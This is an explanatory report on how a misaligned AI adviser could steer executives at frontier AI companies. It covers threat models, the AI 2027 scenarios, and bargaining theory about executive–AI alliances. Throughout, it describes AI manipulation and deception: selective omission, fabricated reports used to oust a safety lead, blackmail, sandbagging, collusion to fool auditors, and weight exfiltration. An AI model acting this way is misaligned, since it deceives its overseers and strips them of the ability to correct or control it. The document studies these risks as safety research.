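# Leader traits and governance structures that make AI developers vulnerable to AI steering

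## AI steering of company leaders: the basic idea

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They use their newest models themselves, often before the public can, and both executives and engineers consult them. Researchers who study this practice worry that a model with goals its developers never intended might gain influence by steering the few people who run the company. Its chances would depend partly on its abilities and partly on what those people want and who can stop them.

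Suppose a chief executive has to decide whether a new system may run with less monitoring. Monitoring slows the work, the research staff are impatient, and the test results fill several hundred pages. The chief executive asks the company's internal model for advice. The same monitors watch copies of that model, so it has a stake in the answer. It recommends less monitoring. Its summary contains no false statements, but it opens with the tests the new system passed and attributes the two failures to flaws in the tests, which is a defensible reading. The chief executive approves the change, the monitoring team carries it out, and nobody in the company has broken a rule.

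The example is invented, but its elements are real. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told an interviewer that "I think with AI and work with my colleagues". *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) cites this remark as a sign of how senior the people using AI already are. Anthropic's August 2026 report on the risks of its own models included a review of the report by one of them, Claude. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Claude's review raised a doubt about the company's reasoning, the opposite of a self-serving answer. He also notes that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a say over its board, could have asked for an external review and had not.

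### Misalignment and internal deployment

A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers did not intend and would not accept. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) uses nearly the same definition and explains how such goals could survive training. Training rewards behaviour, so a goal that happens to produce the rewarded behaviour can persist. A model might also learn to hide its goal to keep it. Almost any goal is easier to pursue with fewer restrictions, so the model in the example gains from lighter monitoring whatever its goal is.

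Anthropic's August report, as quoted by thezvi, defines misalignment at the level of a single computation. A computation is misaligned if it could influence the model's output and a reasonable, fully informed person would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the company's written principles for the model. Honest mistakes don't count. A model with no lasting plan could therefore still count as misaligned if it slants one answer about its own monitoring, and that one answer may be enough to steer a company leader.

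Internal deployment is the use of an AI model inside the company that built it, often before or without public release. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents (AI models that carry out long tasks on their own) doing research and engineering at any one time, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). Stix and colleagues limit "internal deployment" to systems available only to the developer. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) counts any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as research, safety testing or producing training data, even if outsiders can use it too. The broader definition suits this subject because an executive can take slanted advice from a model that is also on sale. Charnock and colleagues don't list advice to executives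 as privileged work, though it can shape a company's research as much as any task they do list.

### Deception, persuasion and alliance

An AI steers a leader when it shifts the leader's decisions toward its own ends, whether or not the leader notices. Steering could take three forms.

In deception, the AI gets the leader to believe something false, for instance about a test result or a rival's progress. It can do this without lying. Dassanayake and colleagues include selective omission in their taxonomy of manipulation, and an online essay, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, suggests that an AI could often persuade just by highlighting some pieces of evidence and ignoring others. In the essay's main example, the AI does lie, using a false accusation and a fabricated report to turn a politician against a trusted human adviser.

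In sincere persuasion, the leader comes to agree with the AI. Dassanayake and colleagues describe employees who become convinced that an AI is owed moral consideration and that the company's restrictions wrong it, and who then argue its case in good faith. A chief executive might similarly come to believe that the company's caution is the real danger because a less careful rival will reach the same capabilities first, and every fact behind that belief could be true.

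In an alliance, the leader knows that the AI has its own goals and cooperates anyway in exchange for something like a lead over competitors or personal power. Dassanayake and colleagues think a small fraction of a frontier company's talented and highly ambitious staff might accept such a bargain. Blackmail is a borderline case, since the leader complies knowingly but gets only silence in return.

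The main reason to distinguish deception, persuasion and alliance is that they require different remedies. A second, independent source of facts protects well against deception. It protects much less against persuasion, where the dispute is over what the facts justify. It is nearly useless against an alliance, because the leader has a motive to exclude that source, so protection has to come from other people with authority. One case can also involve more than one form, as when a leader strikes a bargain with an AI but is badly mistaken about its terms.

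Steering is easy to confuse with a leader's use of an obedient AI to seize power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) treats this danger at length, and its central cases involve AI systems loyal to a single person, so the harmful aims are human. Leaders may well have the means to do this, since insiders may use versions of a model without the safety filters that the public versions carry, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). The distinction is clear in principle but may be invisible in practice, perhaps even to the leader. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a fictional scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, ends with the observation that a chief executive who takes power with a loyal AI looks basically identical from outside to an AI that exploits the chief executive and later turns on him. Forethought also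 notes that people might attempt a coup with AI systems whose misalignment they have not noticed. Such a coup might succeed until the AI systems took power themselves.

AI steering also differs from ordinary bad advice, which comes from an AI with no aims of its own. Models make mistakes, and they are prone to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy. A chief executive who plainly hopes to cut monitoring could get the same encouraging memo from a sycophantic model as from a scheming one. Sycophantic errors lean toward what the user wants to hear, while steering leans toward what serves the AI. Telling them apart therefore requires comparing many answers, especially in cases where the leader's wishes and the AI's interests differ.

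### The decisions worth steering

AI agents now do much of the daily work of building AI, but Pistillo and colleagues find that people still make the consequential go/no-go decisions. These people are chief executives, chief scientists, the officers responsible for safety policies, and members of safety and security committees. The paper's examples of such decisions include approving a costly training run, deploying a model inside or outside the company, and weakening the oversight of agents. The table lists the decisions that would matter most to a misaligned AI.

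| Decision | What a misaligned AI could gain |
|---|---|
| Release: whether a model goes into use, inside the company or outside | More copies at work in more places |
| Monitoring: how closely people and other AI systems watch it | A lower chance that anyone notices what it does |
| Security: how well the company guards its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | An easier way to copy itself out of the company |
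| Access: which systems agents may use without asking | The means to alter code, data or test results |
| Budgets: how much computing power and staff time goes to safety work | Less research that could expose or correct its goals |
| Training: what the next model learns to do, and who checks it | Successors that share its goals |

Pistillo and colleagues worry that once AI agents hold these powers directly, they could, for example, approve safety experiments that waste resources or push research toward the kinds of model that are hardest to monitor. Steering would produce the same results earlier, while humans still formally approve the decisions. A company could reserve every power in the table for humans and still be vulnerable if those humans rely on an AI to tell them the facts. Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring this by giving the responsible people some deliberately flawed proposals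 from AI agents and counting how many they override.

Steering a leader differs from steering an engineer. The examples in Dassanayake and colleagues mostly concern employees with technical access, who might copy out the weights or grant an AI extra permissions. An engineer who does that breaks a rule, leaves traces in the logs and has to hide it from colleagues. A chief executive has more to gain from a bargain with the AI and can change the rules, for example by ordering less monitoring, which the staff who would have reported the engineer then carry out as an instruction. An engineer can also often run the code to see whether the AI was right, but no quick test shows whether a model is safe enough to release. Pistillo and colleagues expect misalignment to be harder to spot in such high-level decisions than in narrow tasks.

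Some protections make leaders harder to steer. They have lawyers, boards and independent human advisers. Their orders pass through many people, any of whom may refuse or talk to a journalist. Most leaders also could not tamper with a model themselves. This last protection is limited, because a leader who has something to hide but lacks the skill to tamper with the model has a reason to ask the AI for help, as the chief executive does in the AI Futures Project scenario.

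### Conditions that could make steering easier

Exposure is how likely an attempt at steering is to end in a company decision that serves the AI, given the company's leaders and structure. It is separate from the question of whether the company's models are misaligned at all. A company with a trustworthy model and no functioning board has high exposure and, for the moment, no problem. Seven conditions plausibly raise exposure:

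- Concentrated authority means that an AI has to win over only one person, or very few.
- Secrecy, including compartmentalization (restricting each person's knowledge to what their task requires), leaves fewer people able to see that the AI's account is wrong.
- Ambition and grievance give an AI something to offer a leader, and an enemy to offer it against.
- Isolation from dissent removes the colleague who would have said that the recommendation looked odd.
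- AI in place of staff takes away people who might refuse an order, and makes the leader depend on AI systems for information.
- Weak boards cannot reverse a bad decision in time, or never hear of it.
- Race pressure turns every delay for checking into an apparent gift to a competitor.

Several of these factors work by removing checks, meaning people or bodies able to question, delay or overrule a leader's decision. Their effects are hypotheses, and some of the factors can also protect against steering. A chief executive with undivided authority can shut down a suspect model in an afternoon, without waiting for a committee that the same model may have briefed. Secrecy can keep details of the company's safeguards from the model as well as from the staff.

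### Direct and indirect evidence

There is no confirmed public case of a misaligned AI steering the leadership of the company that built it. How reassuring this is remains debatable, because a successful attempt would look like an ordinary executive decision and outsiders see little of what happens inside these companies. Tests for misalignment are also imperfect. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard evaluations recently failed to distinguish production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. They also date the first real incidents of internally deployed agents getting out of control to 2026, but their examples are attempted hacks of government websites and outside companies, which are very different from winning over an executive.

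AI developers' own risk assessments address this subject only indirectly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) defines sabotage broadly enough to cover an AI that manipulates an organisation's decision-making. But of the eight pathways to catastrophe it details, only one involves slanting the information that reaches decision-makers, and that one concerns major governments. None concerns Anthropic's own executives. Anthropic judged the government pathway unlikely, mainly because it had found no coherent hidden goals in Claude Opus 4.6, its model at the time, and because a model would have to act often and in many contexts to influence a government. It added that governments use its models less freely than Anthropic itself does.

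Only part of that reasoning applies to the company's own leaders. The finding about hidden goals applies equally to them, and Anthropic can monitor its models far more closely internally than when a customer uses them. But the point about restricted use has the opposite implication inside Anthropic, and an AI might need fewer nudges to sway a company with a handful of decision-makers than to sway a government. The overall estimate has also risen since February. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that the company had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, and that it had a more powerful model in-house with no plan to release it.

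The remaining evidence is indirect. Threat models and scenarios can show that a route to influence is coherent, but not how often anyone would take it. Bargaining theory helps assess whether an alliance could hold. Experiments come closest to the behaviour itself. In Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, for instance, five models from several developers each resorted to blackmail in roughly 80 or more of 100 runs in a simulated company. However, the researchers had deliberately looked for situations that would elicit harmful behaviour, and no real executive was targeted. Studies of executives and historical cases involve real leaders, but the flatterers and conspirators around them are human. Accounts from inside AI companies describe the relevant people and technology, but they are incomplete and often come from someone on one side of a dispute. Company charters and safety policies are more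 reliable evidence, at least of who may formally overrule a chief executive.

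## Threat models: how an AI adviser could win a leader's trust

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, the steps that would achieve it, and the weaknesses each step relies on. In July 2025, Dassanayake and colleagues published one in which the attacker is a misaligned AI and the targets are employees of the company that built it. They argue that such an AI would probably try to manipulate those employees, that it would probably succeed within a few years unless companies prepared specifically for manipulation, and that the outcome could be catastrophic. Parts of this argument are stronger for a chief executive than for an engineer.

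### Why an AI might try manipulation, and why it might work

The claim that an AI would try to steer its developer rests partly on how models already behave in tests, such as Anthropic's contrived blackmail simulations, and also on opportunity. People are usually the weakest part of a security system, and staff at every level of a frontier developer are likely to deal with the model. Dassanayake and colleagues mention another experiment that may matter more for leaders than the blackmail. Models that researchers had trained to win users' approval learned to single out vulnerable users and give them harmful encouragement, while behaving properly with everyone else. Such a model could behave properly with thousands of engineers and still give harmful encouragement to one susceptible chief executive.

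An AI adviser's attempt to manipulate a leader could succeed because of the AI's advantages and the company's weaknesses. An AI doesn't tire, it can use what it learns about a person in ordinary work, and its training data probably includes a large literature on manipulation. That literature covers MICE, intelligence officers' acronym for the motives that make people recruitable: money, ideology, coercion and ego. Among company weaknesses, Dassanayake and colleagues name competitive pressure, which an AI could invoke at tense moments to justify a risk, and gaps in technical knowledge, which make deception harder to catch. Both are worse for a chief executive, who answers for the company's position in the race and seldom has time to check technical work. Manipulation can also be hard to notice, because slanted advice tends to look like help and a campaign spread over many conversations may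 not contain a single suspicious message.

In 2025 the same researchers thought that existing models probably could not carry out a sophisticated campaign of this kind, but that judgement is now dated. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 462* that a large study has since found AI systems more persuasive than expert humans in text conversations, though changing a stranger's mind about a policy is a much smaller task than steering an executive for months.

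Dassanayake and colleagues describe two routes from successful manipulation to catastrophe. In one, an employee helps the AI copy itself out of the company. In the other, the AI gradually changes the company's culture, so that thorough testing seems timid, the race seems more urgent than it is and regulators seem like opponents. The second route works mainly through leaders, who decide what the company rewards. A disaster would still require further steps, such as the AI spreading across the internet and gathering resources, and for those steps the researchers rely on other people's work.

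Companies may be overlooking this problem entirely. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) compares one worked example of a safety case, for a company called RobotCorp, with official guidance on human insiders. The example assumed that the AI was misaligned but did not address the possibility that it might be a bad influence on employees.

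### Incentives, persuasion and deception

Dassanayake and colleagues divide manipulation into deception, persuasion and incentivisation, each with two forms. Persuasion here includes playing on a person's emotions and biases, and incentivisation means changing what the target stands to gain or lose. The examples in the table are invented and show what each form might look like if the target were a chief executive.

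| Type | Form | Example aimed at a chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| Incentivisation | Inducement | The AI offers a research shortcut worth a six-month lead if its copies may run with less supervision. |
| Incentivisation | Coercion | Before a decision on retiring the model, the AI lets slip that it has read some embarrassing messages. |
| Persuasion | Rational | A sound memo sets out what another month of testing would cost in customers and staff. |
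| Persuasion | Non-rational | The AI remarks that few founders would have the nerve to overrule such a cautious safety team. |
| Deception | Explicit | The AI reports that a rival has finished training a stronger model, which is untrue. |
| Deception | Implicit | A summary of test results leaves out the two that went badly. |

An alliance between a leader and an AI is a form of inducement. Whether they could trust each other to keep the bargain is a question for bargaining theory.

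Many of the techniques that Dassanayake and colleagues list have effects that build up over time. One is to secure a small agreement and build on it. A chief executive who exempts one low-risk project from safety review has a precedent for exempting the next, and each exemption may be too minor for anyone to mention to the board. Another is to undermine the target's confidence so that they rely more on the adviser. A third is to make a position seem widely supported, which is easy if the AI also drafts other managers' memos.

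### How good advice builds trust

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* considers a situation in which believing an AI is usually sensible, whereas people tend to picture persuasion as a salesman's pitch that the listener knows to resist. Its main character is a busy politician whose most capable adviser is an AI. After the politician dismissed the AI's concerns about an infrastructure bill, the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs and the politician's approval rating collapsed. The AI spent hours helping to limit the damage, and the politician concluded that it is wise to listen when the AI pushes back.

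The AI has manipulated nobody so far, and its record is real. But the record is evidence of competence and very little evidence of aims, because an AI with hidden goals would have given the same good advice about the bill. An AI with hidden goals would give different advice from one without them on questions such as how closely to monitor the AI or when to replace it. A leader has few past results for judging that advice, since nobody learns quickly whether a model needed more monitoring than it got.

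Next, the AI comes to influence what the leader and the people around them see. It summarises documents, ranks messages and helps staff with their work. Something like this already happens in safety monitoring. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week and that people read about 50, chosen after automated filtering and AI summaries. These readers see a selection that AI systems made, though this is a sensible way to use scarce human attention.

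In the essay, the AI then falsely tells the politician that a longtime adviser is secretly working against them. The chief of staff has noticed the adviser's absences, a think tank report concludes that the adviser's past recommendations were misguided, and angry constituents write in about an issue he had said to ignore. The AI fabricated the report and some of the letters. When the politician asks for evidence against the accusation, the AI gives the weakest counterarguments it has. Half a dozen sources agree, but all of them trace back in some way to the same AI.

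At an AI developer, the target might be a head of safety who has asked to delay a release by six weeks. The chief executive's AI adviser mentions that she has missed several planning meetings. The chief of staff has the same impression from a weekly summary that an AI wrote. An internal review, also drafted with AI, finds that most of the problems her team warned about in the past did not occur. The AI that sorts the chief executive's inbox now ranks complaints about her from other departments higher, so the chief executive begins to see them. All of this information is true. The adviser then adds, in the same tone and format, the false claim that she has been sharing the test results with a competitor. The chief executive takes her off the release committee, which removes the release's main opponent and leaves one fewer person who could question the next doubtful claim.

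This is easier in a company than in politics in some ways, because the chief executive can reassign her the same day, the evidence is confidential, and an internal model may be able to read much of the company's correspondence. It is harder in other ways, because the chief executive can ask her in person, colleagues know why she missed the meetings, and a lawyer would want proof before anyone accused her formally. One frank conversation could undo a month of preparation, so the story works best with a leader who has stopped having such conversations.

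The essay lists eight influences on what people believe and asks which of them an AI could use:

- the source's past usefulness
- the beliefs of people nearby
- the views of authorities
- repeated exposure to a claim
- self-interest
- fit with one's identity and existing beliefs
- evidence
- a general habit of seeking the truth

Only the last is hard for an AI to exploit, and according to the essay, few busy officials are likely to practise it. At a frontier developer, self-interest probably deserves more weight than the essay gives it. Much of a founder's wealth and reputation depends on the company moving fast, and an AI seeking fewer restrictions would often recommend doing so.

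An AI in this position also needs to succeed only occasionally, on particular decisions, while the leader would have to be on guard all the time. The AI loses this advantage if its failed attempts are punished, but a leader who doesn't compare many of its answers may well take a lie for an ordinary mistake, since advisers are sometimes wrong.

### What the published scenarios assume

Scenarios present the mechanism as a sequence of events, so their writers must specify the kind of leader and company involved. The best known is AI 2027, a forecast in story form from the AI Futures Project. Its fictional developer, OpenBrain, has a misaligned model called Agent-4 that does most of the research and runs the company's cybersecurity. The staff can barely follow its work. Their role is roughly that of a company's board of directors, in that they are formally in charge but depend on what the AI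 tells them.

In the AI 2027 scenario, researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them, but no proof. A joint committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to keep using it, with a Chinese rival two months behind. The chief executive "feigns neutrality" and suggests a compromise that lets the company continue at almost full speed. The committee votes 6–4 to continue. A few quick fixes make the warning signs disappear, and Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4. With access to the company's messages and email, Agent-5 is better at office politics than any group of humans. It prevents evidence that would alarm the committee from appearing and makes sure reassuring evidence appears promptly.

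No single person controls this company. It has a committee with outside members, a safety team that speaks up, and even a leak to the *New York Times*, but these checks are not enough. The committee makes its worst decision before Agent-5 exists, when the model has done little to influence the members except hide what it is. The members want to win the race, and the available evidence lets them believe they can. After that, each month without visible trouble makes the decision look better. The lesson for governance is that a committee offers little protection if the AI it oversees also produces the evidence the members see.

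An AI may be able to exploit divisions within a committee. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, said in a November 2026 lecture that an AI working against a company could "recruit human allies" or "play off humans with conflicting goals" (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). To reverse a 6–4 vote, an AI would have had to persuade two members to switch sides.

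AI 2027 has a second ending, which branches off at the same vote. In it, outside researchers are brought in and the company switches to a design whose reasoning people can read, so they catch misalignment as it emerges. This is weak evidence for outside review, because the ending was meant to describe a path on which humans stay in control, and some safeguard had to work for that to happen.

The AI Futures Project's October 2025 scenario, in which a chief executive takes over the world, instead assumes that the AI has the goals its developers gave it, though nobody can reliably confirm this. One company has a commanding lead, and its chief executive is power-hungry and afraid that the government will push him aside. He uses an AI model as a sounding board for company policy. He also has a version that never refuses a request and keeps no logs, and the longer he discusses his plan with it,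 the more feasible the plan seems. He then tells a few submissive employees that he is investigating spies, and they give him the access he still lacks. Fear of spies has already stopped the teams from talking to one another, so nobody sees everything that is happening.

The AI in this scenario is obedient, so this is a case of a human misusing a tool. Most of the conditions that help the chief executive do this would help a misaligned AI use him just as much. They include unlogged conversations, isolated teams, compliant staff and his ability to collect permissions. The difficulty of confirming an AI's goals would matter more, because the chief executive could not be sure of them either. The scenario suggests that this uncertainty might deter some would-be dictators.

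Two of the conditions apply only partly to AI steering. A leader's hunger for power matters if the AI is offering an alliance, but an AI can still deceive a modest and well-meaning leader. A commanding lead is a condition because taking over a country is difficult while rivals are close. Steering one company's release decision requires no such lead, and in AI 2027 the close race keeps the committee from stopping. The AI Futures team's guesses of 2% to 20% for a chief executive becoming dictator also don't apply, since they are conditional on no AI takeover.

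### Objections

One objection is that people resist beliefs that go against their interests. The essay replies that an AI can usually present a request as being in the leader's interest, and that leaders who distrust a very capable adviser will fall behind those who trust it. The first point is convincing for beliefs that already suit the leader, such as the idea that the company can safely move faster. It is weaker when the AI wants something the leader would lose by granting. An AI that hoped to avoid replacement would have to talk its developer out of building a better model, against the developer's commercial incentives. In AI 2027, Agent-4 doesn't try this and instead secretly does poor work on the research that would make it obsolete. So the objection probably rules out some of the AI's aims and leaves those that suit the leader's existing plans. The claim that distrustful leaders fall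 behind is a guess, and it depends on how long it takes to check the AI's advice.

Another objection is that the people harmed by a lie will expose it, since they have every reason to. The essay answers that correct information often fails to reach people or fails to change their minds, and gives the example of tobacco executives who went on maintaining that smoking was safe. The example fits poorly, because documents that later came out in court showed that many in the industry knew better, so their problem was incentives more than ignorance. The essay's stronger point is that an AI that filters a leader's information may never show them the correction, or may summarise it uncharitably. Even if the correction reaches the leader, it is one argument against many. A wronged head of safety who can go straight to the board has a better chance of exposing the lie than one whose only route is a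 message that the AI will summarise. The correction also has to come early enough, since the company can't easily take back a release once the model is in use.

### Rival AI advisers as checks on each other

A more practical suggestion is to consult several AIs. If a second, equally capable AI wanted to expose the first one's lies, the leader would have a second opinion as good as the first. But the essay notes that the second AI might not want to expose a lie, or might not be in a position to see it.

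The scenarios include a failure of each kind. In AI 2027, the Chinese rival's AI works out what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same, and makes a deal with it against humanity's interests. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, rival chief executives insist on having their own AIs audit OpenBrain's model, but by then it is so far ahead that it recognises the tests and fools the auditors. Its clean results make the rivals' remaining doubts look like envy. There is also some evidence that real models may not readily inform on each other. Researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz gave seven models tasks that would lead to another model's shutdown, and Fortune (2026) described the results as chatbots defying orders to protect a peer.

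A leader who does hear two AIs disagree still has to decide how to respond. According to the essay, some leaders would discover the lie, but others might dismiss the disagreement as a glitch, come to trust one AI far too much, or distrust both and lose the benefit of either. A procedure for settling disagreements would help. Researchers have worked on one, called AI debate, for years, but nobody knows how well it would work here.

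An AI company also has particular trouble finding a second adviser. The obvious candidates are another copy of its own model, which would share any hidden goal, or an older model, which may be too weak to notice a subtle slant. A competitor's model would be more independent, but the company would have to show it confidential results. Even so, the proposal seems more useful than the scenarios suggest, at least against deception. The second AI doesn't have to be trustworthy if it can point to something a person can check, such as two missing test results. Any estimate of how readily AIs with different goals would collude is still a guess.

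### Is there a ceiling on persuasion?

The last objection is that persuasion may have limits that no amount of intelligence can overcome. A commenter on the essay compared AIs to human technical advisers, who often exaggerate the dangers in their own field or let their politics influence their advice. Politicians trust these advisers too much or too little, and democracies survive. The essay's author replied that a capable AI would be an executive assistant as well as an adviser, would control much of what the leader reads, and might take over much of the leader's thinking. The commenter agreed that leaders would be strongly tempted to defer to very capable systems, but objected to calling this persuasion. In the commenter's view, the danger is that leaders will defer to the AI on every strategic question because it is good at strategy.

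That is probably the better description, and it makes the ceiling on an AI's persuasive skill less important. The essay claims only that an AI could get most people to do something slightly crazy, such as distrusting a loyal adviser, not that it could convince them that 1+1=3. AI 2027 says its story would still make sense if Agent-5 had only the political skill of an ordinary corporate lobbyist. But companies deal with lobbyists and consultants every day and mostly keep control of their decisions, partly because lobbyists don't also write the company's minutes. If the threat requires only ordinary skill, the rest of its strength must come from the AI's position, which a company can change.

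A commenter on the AI Futures Project's scenario guessed, with low confidence, that subtle manipulation by an AI less politically skilled than Agent-5 would multiply a chief executive's odds of becoming dictator by ten at most. He found this reassuring because those odds are tiny, and a one-in-a-thousand chance would rise only to about 1%. The same factor would be alarming for an ordinary company decision. If a committee had a 20% chance of approving an early release, multiplying the odds by ten would raise that chance to about 71%. Ten may be far too high for an experienced committee, and nobody has measured the actual factor.

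The argument also depends on an AI pursuing one hidden aim across months of separate conversations, through many copies that may not share a memory. In 2025 Dassanayake and colleagues thought that existing models could not coordinate this way without communicating and still struggled with long-term plans. Models have since become much better at long tasks, and copies that write to the same company documents can easily pass information to one another. None of this shows that a model would use such abilities to deceive its employer. Dassanayake and colleagues also knew of no test of whether a frontier model could pursue a misaligned goal by manipulating people in a realistic setting. An earlier test from Anthropic came fairly close. People made business decisions based on more material than they could absorb without the model's help, while the model nudged them toward the wrong answer. But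 the decisions were fictional, and the researchers had told the model to mislead people.

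## Bargaining theory: could an executive and a misaligned AI trust each other?

Of the three forms of steering, only an alliance depends on a promise. The executive gives the AI something now, such as lighter monitoring, and expects something later, such as a decisive lead over rivals. No court would enforce the bargain, and neither party could complain in public if the other broke it, so each has to believe that the other will still want to keep it later. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem for decades, mostly using examples from wars and dictatorships. Their work suggests that an executive who understood the bargain would usually have good reason to refuse it.

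### How shifting power undoes a bargain

A commitment problem arises when a bargain would benefit both sides but fails because one side would later gain by breaking it. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to kill the other by stealth, but both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot the other in the back. The threat of retaliation can often keep people honest when they deal with each other repeatedly, but it doesn't work here because a dead victim can't retaliate.

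Fearon's more important case is a state whose power is growing. It would gladly promise a weakening neighbour to show restraint later, since that might avert a war now, but once it is strong it will have no reason to settle for less than its strength can get. The neighbour knows this and may attack while it still can. The mistrust comes from the shift in power, and can arise even when both states understand each other's motives and neither is especially greedy. An executive who knew exactly what an AI wanted could therefore still be unable to rely on its word.

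Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how far power has to shift before a bargain fails. In his model, two parties share a benefit worth 1 in each period. They value next period's benefit at a fraction δ of this period's, so the whole stream is worth B = 1/(1 − δ). Either party can also act alone, for instance by starting a war, and secure a certain amount for itself, though this wastes part of the total. Suppose the rising party will be able to secure M next period. Nobody will believe a promise that leaves it with less than M, because it could simply take M. The most it can credibly offer now is therefore

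1 + δ(B − M),

which is all of this period's benefit plus whatever will remain after it has taken its share. If the other party can secure more than that by acting now, it acts.

Suppose δ is 0.9, so the total is worth 10, and an executive could secure 6 by retraining the AI and carrying on without its secret help. If M, the amount the AI will be able to secure next year, is 3, the AI can credibly offer 7.3, and the executive does better with the alliance. If M is 9, the AI can credibly offer only 1.9. The alliance fails once M passes about 4.4, even if some way of sharing the 10 would leave both better off than retraining would.

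An AI needs an executive to sign orders, reassure the board and block retraining. It needs the executive less once it holds the relevant permissions itself or has copies running where the company can't reach them. If this shift takes many years, the AI can reward the executive along the way. If it takes a few months, Powell's condition suggests that no promise about the future will be very credible.

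One remedy Fearon mentions is for the rising state to give up some of its new strength. The AI could similarly leave the executive a reliable way to shut it down. But the AI probably wanted the alliance in order to escape that kind of control, so offering its best guarantee would mean giving up what it is bargaining for.

Some concessions also change the balance of power. In 1939, the Soviet Union demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin apparently considered necessary to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries went to war. Relaxing monitoring, security or access permissions shifts power in a similar way, because an executive who does so as an opening gesture has less to bargain with afterwards.

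This gives a patient AI a reason to ask for very little at a time. Powell describes a later model by Fearon in which one state makes a series of small territorial demands. Each demand leaves the other state indifferent between yielding and fighting, so it always yields. The result depends on small concessions causing only small shifts in power. If one concession shifts power suddenly, as the loss of a mountain pass might, bargaining can fail and lead to war. An executive might face a similar shift by allowing the AI to copy its own weights. A hundred minor exemptions from monitoring could give the AI much of the same power without provoking a confrontation.

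### Rulers, supporters and viziers

Rulers have a similar problem with the people who put them in power. *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson, 2008) models a leader who needs captains to defeat rivals. The captains fight first and collect their reward after the victory, when the leader can enjoy power without them until the next challenger arrives.

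Myerson compares leaders by what happens after they break a promise. An absolute leader deals with each captain separately, so a cheated captain can withdraw support but the others never hear about it. Other leaders bring their captains together in a court, where all of them may withdraw support if the leader mistreats one. If the court is strong, the leader falls immediately.

In Myerson's numerical example, ruling brings an income of 90. Absolute leaders can't credibly recruit anyone if their rivals have more than about 12 captains, while leaders with strong courts recruit 30 each and pay them five-sixths of the income. Against rivals with 30 captains, a ruler who cheated everyone and waited for the next challenger could expect a total worth 360, while keeping faith with the captains would be worth at most about 109. Only the prospect of immediate removal makes keeping faith the better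 choice, so a leader can gain support by being easier to depose.

An executive in a secret alliance with a misaligned AI would have no one who could help punish it for breaking a promise. Nobody else would know about the promise, and the executive couldn't tell the board without confessing. The executive could try to recruit other people who would act together to shut the AI down if it broke its word, but any of them might report the alliance instead. They would also need the power to shut it down, or the AI's promise would be no more credible than before. Similarly, Meng argues in *Accessing the State* that institutions constrain a dictator only when they give other members of the elite enough access to the state to become potential challengers.

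Advisers can be dangerous to rulers too. In *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin model a ruler choosing a vizier, a close adviser whom plotters may try to win over. A competent vizier can better judge when the ruler is vulnerable, and so when treason would benefit him. Rulers, especially weak ones, may therefore prefer a loyal but less competent vizier. Offering a larger reward helps only to a point, because the vizier receives it only if the ruler survives. Egorov and Sonin (2024) write that dictators almost always end up in an "informational vacuum", surrounded by loyal but incompetent subordinates.

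An AI adviser may seem both loyal and competent, but its record of good advice is little evidence of its aims. A ruler who fears betrayal can choose a less capable adviser, but an executive who chose a less capable AI would probably fall behind competitors. The risk of being misled is greatest for an executive who has already replaced able colleagues with loyal ones, because nobody is left who can judge the AI's advice.

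The original vizier model is an imperfect fit because its vizier betrays the ruler to somebody else. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach and his co-authors are working on a version in which the adviser can try to take the ruler's place, which is closer to the case of a misaligned AI. The original model is also very simple. One of its two creators, in The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), called it a "toy model" that gives a rough idea of how things work but is often no use for precise estimates. The same caution applies to Myerson's captains and Powell's states, which resemble executives and AIs only in their incentives.

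### A worked bargain

Suppose an executive's prospects are worth 40 without an alliance. With one, they are worth 100 if the AI keeps its promise and 0 if it doesn't. If the chance of a kept promise is q, the alliance is worth 100q, so accepting is better than refusing only if q is above 0.4. In general, q must be above (R − B) / (K − B), where R is the value of refusing, K is the value of a kept promise and B is the value of a broken one. The numbers in the table are invented, but they show how much this threshold depends on the executive's circumstances.

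| Executive's situation | Refuses | Promise kept | Promise broken | Chance needed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Secure in the job | 40 | 100 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Aggrieved, and about to lose the job | 15 | 100 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Secure, with 30 paid in advance | 40 | 100 | 30 | 0.14 |
| Secure, and concerned about harm to others | 40 | 100 | −200 | 0.80 |

A grievance lowers the bar from 0.4 to 0.15 by leaving the executive with less to lose, even though the AI is no more trustworthy. This is one reason spy agencies look for disgruntled people. A reward given in advance lowers the bar about as much, provided the executive can keep it after a betrayal. A boardroom victory over a rival might qualify, but shares in the company might be worthless if the AI took control of it. Concern for other people raises the bar, since a misaligned AI that breaks its promise could do far more damage than ruining one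 career.

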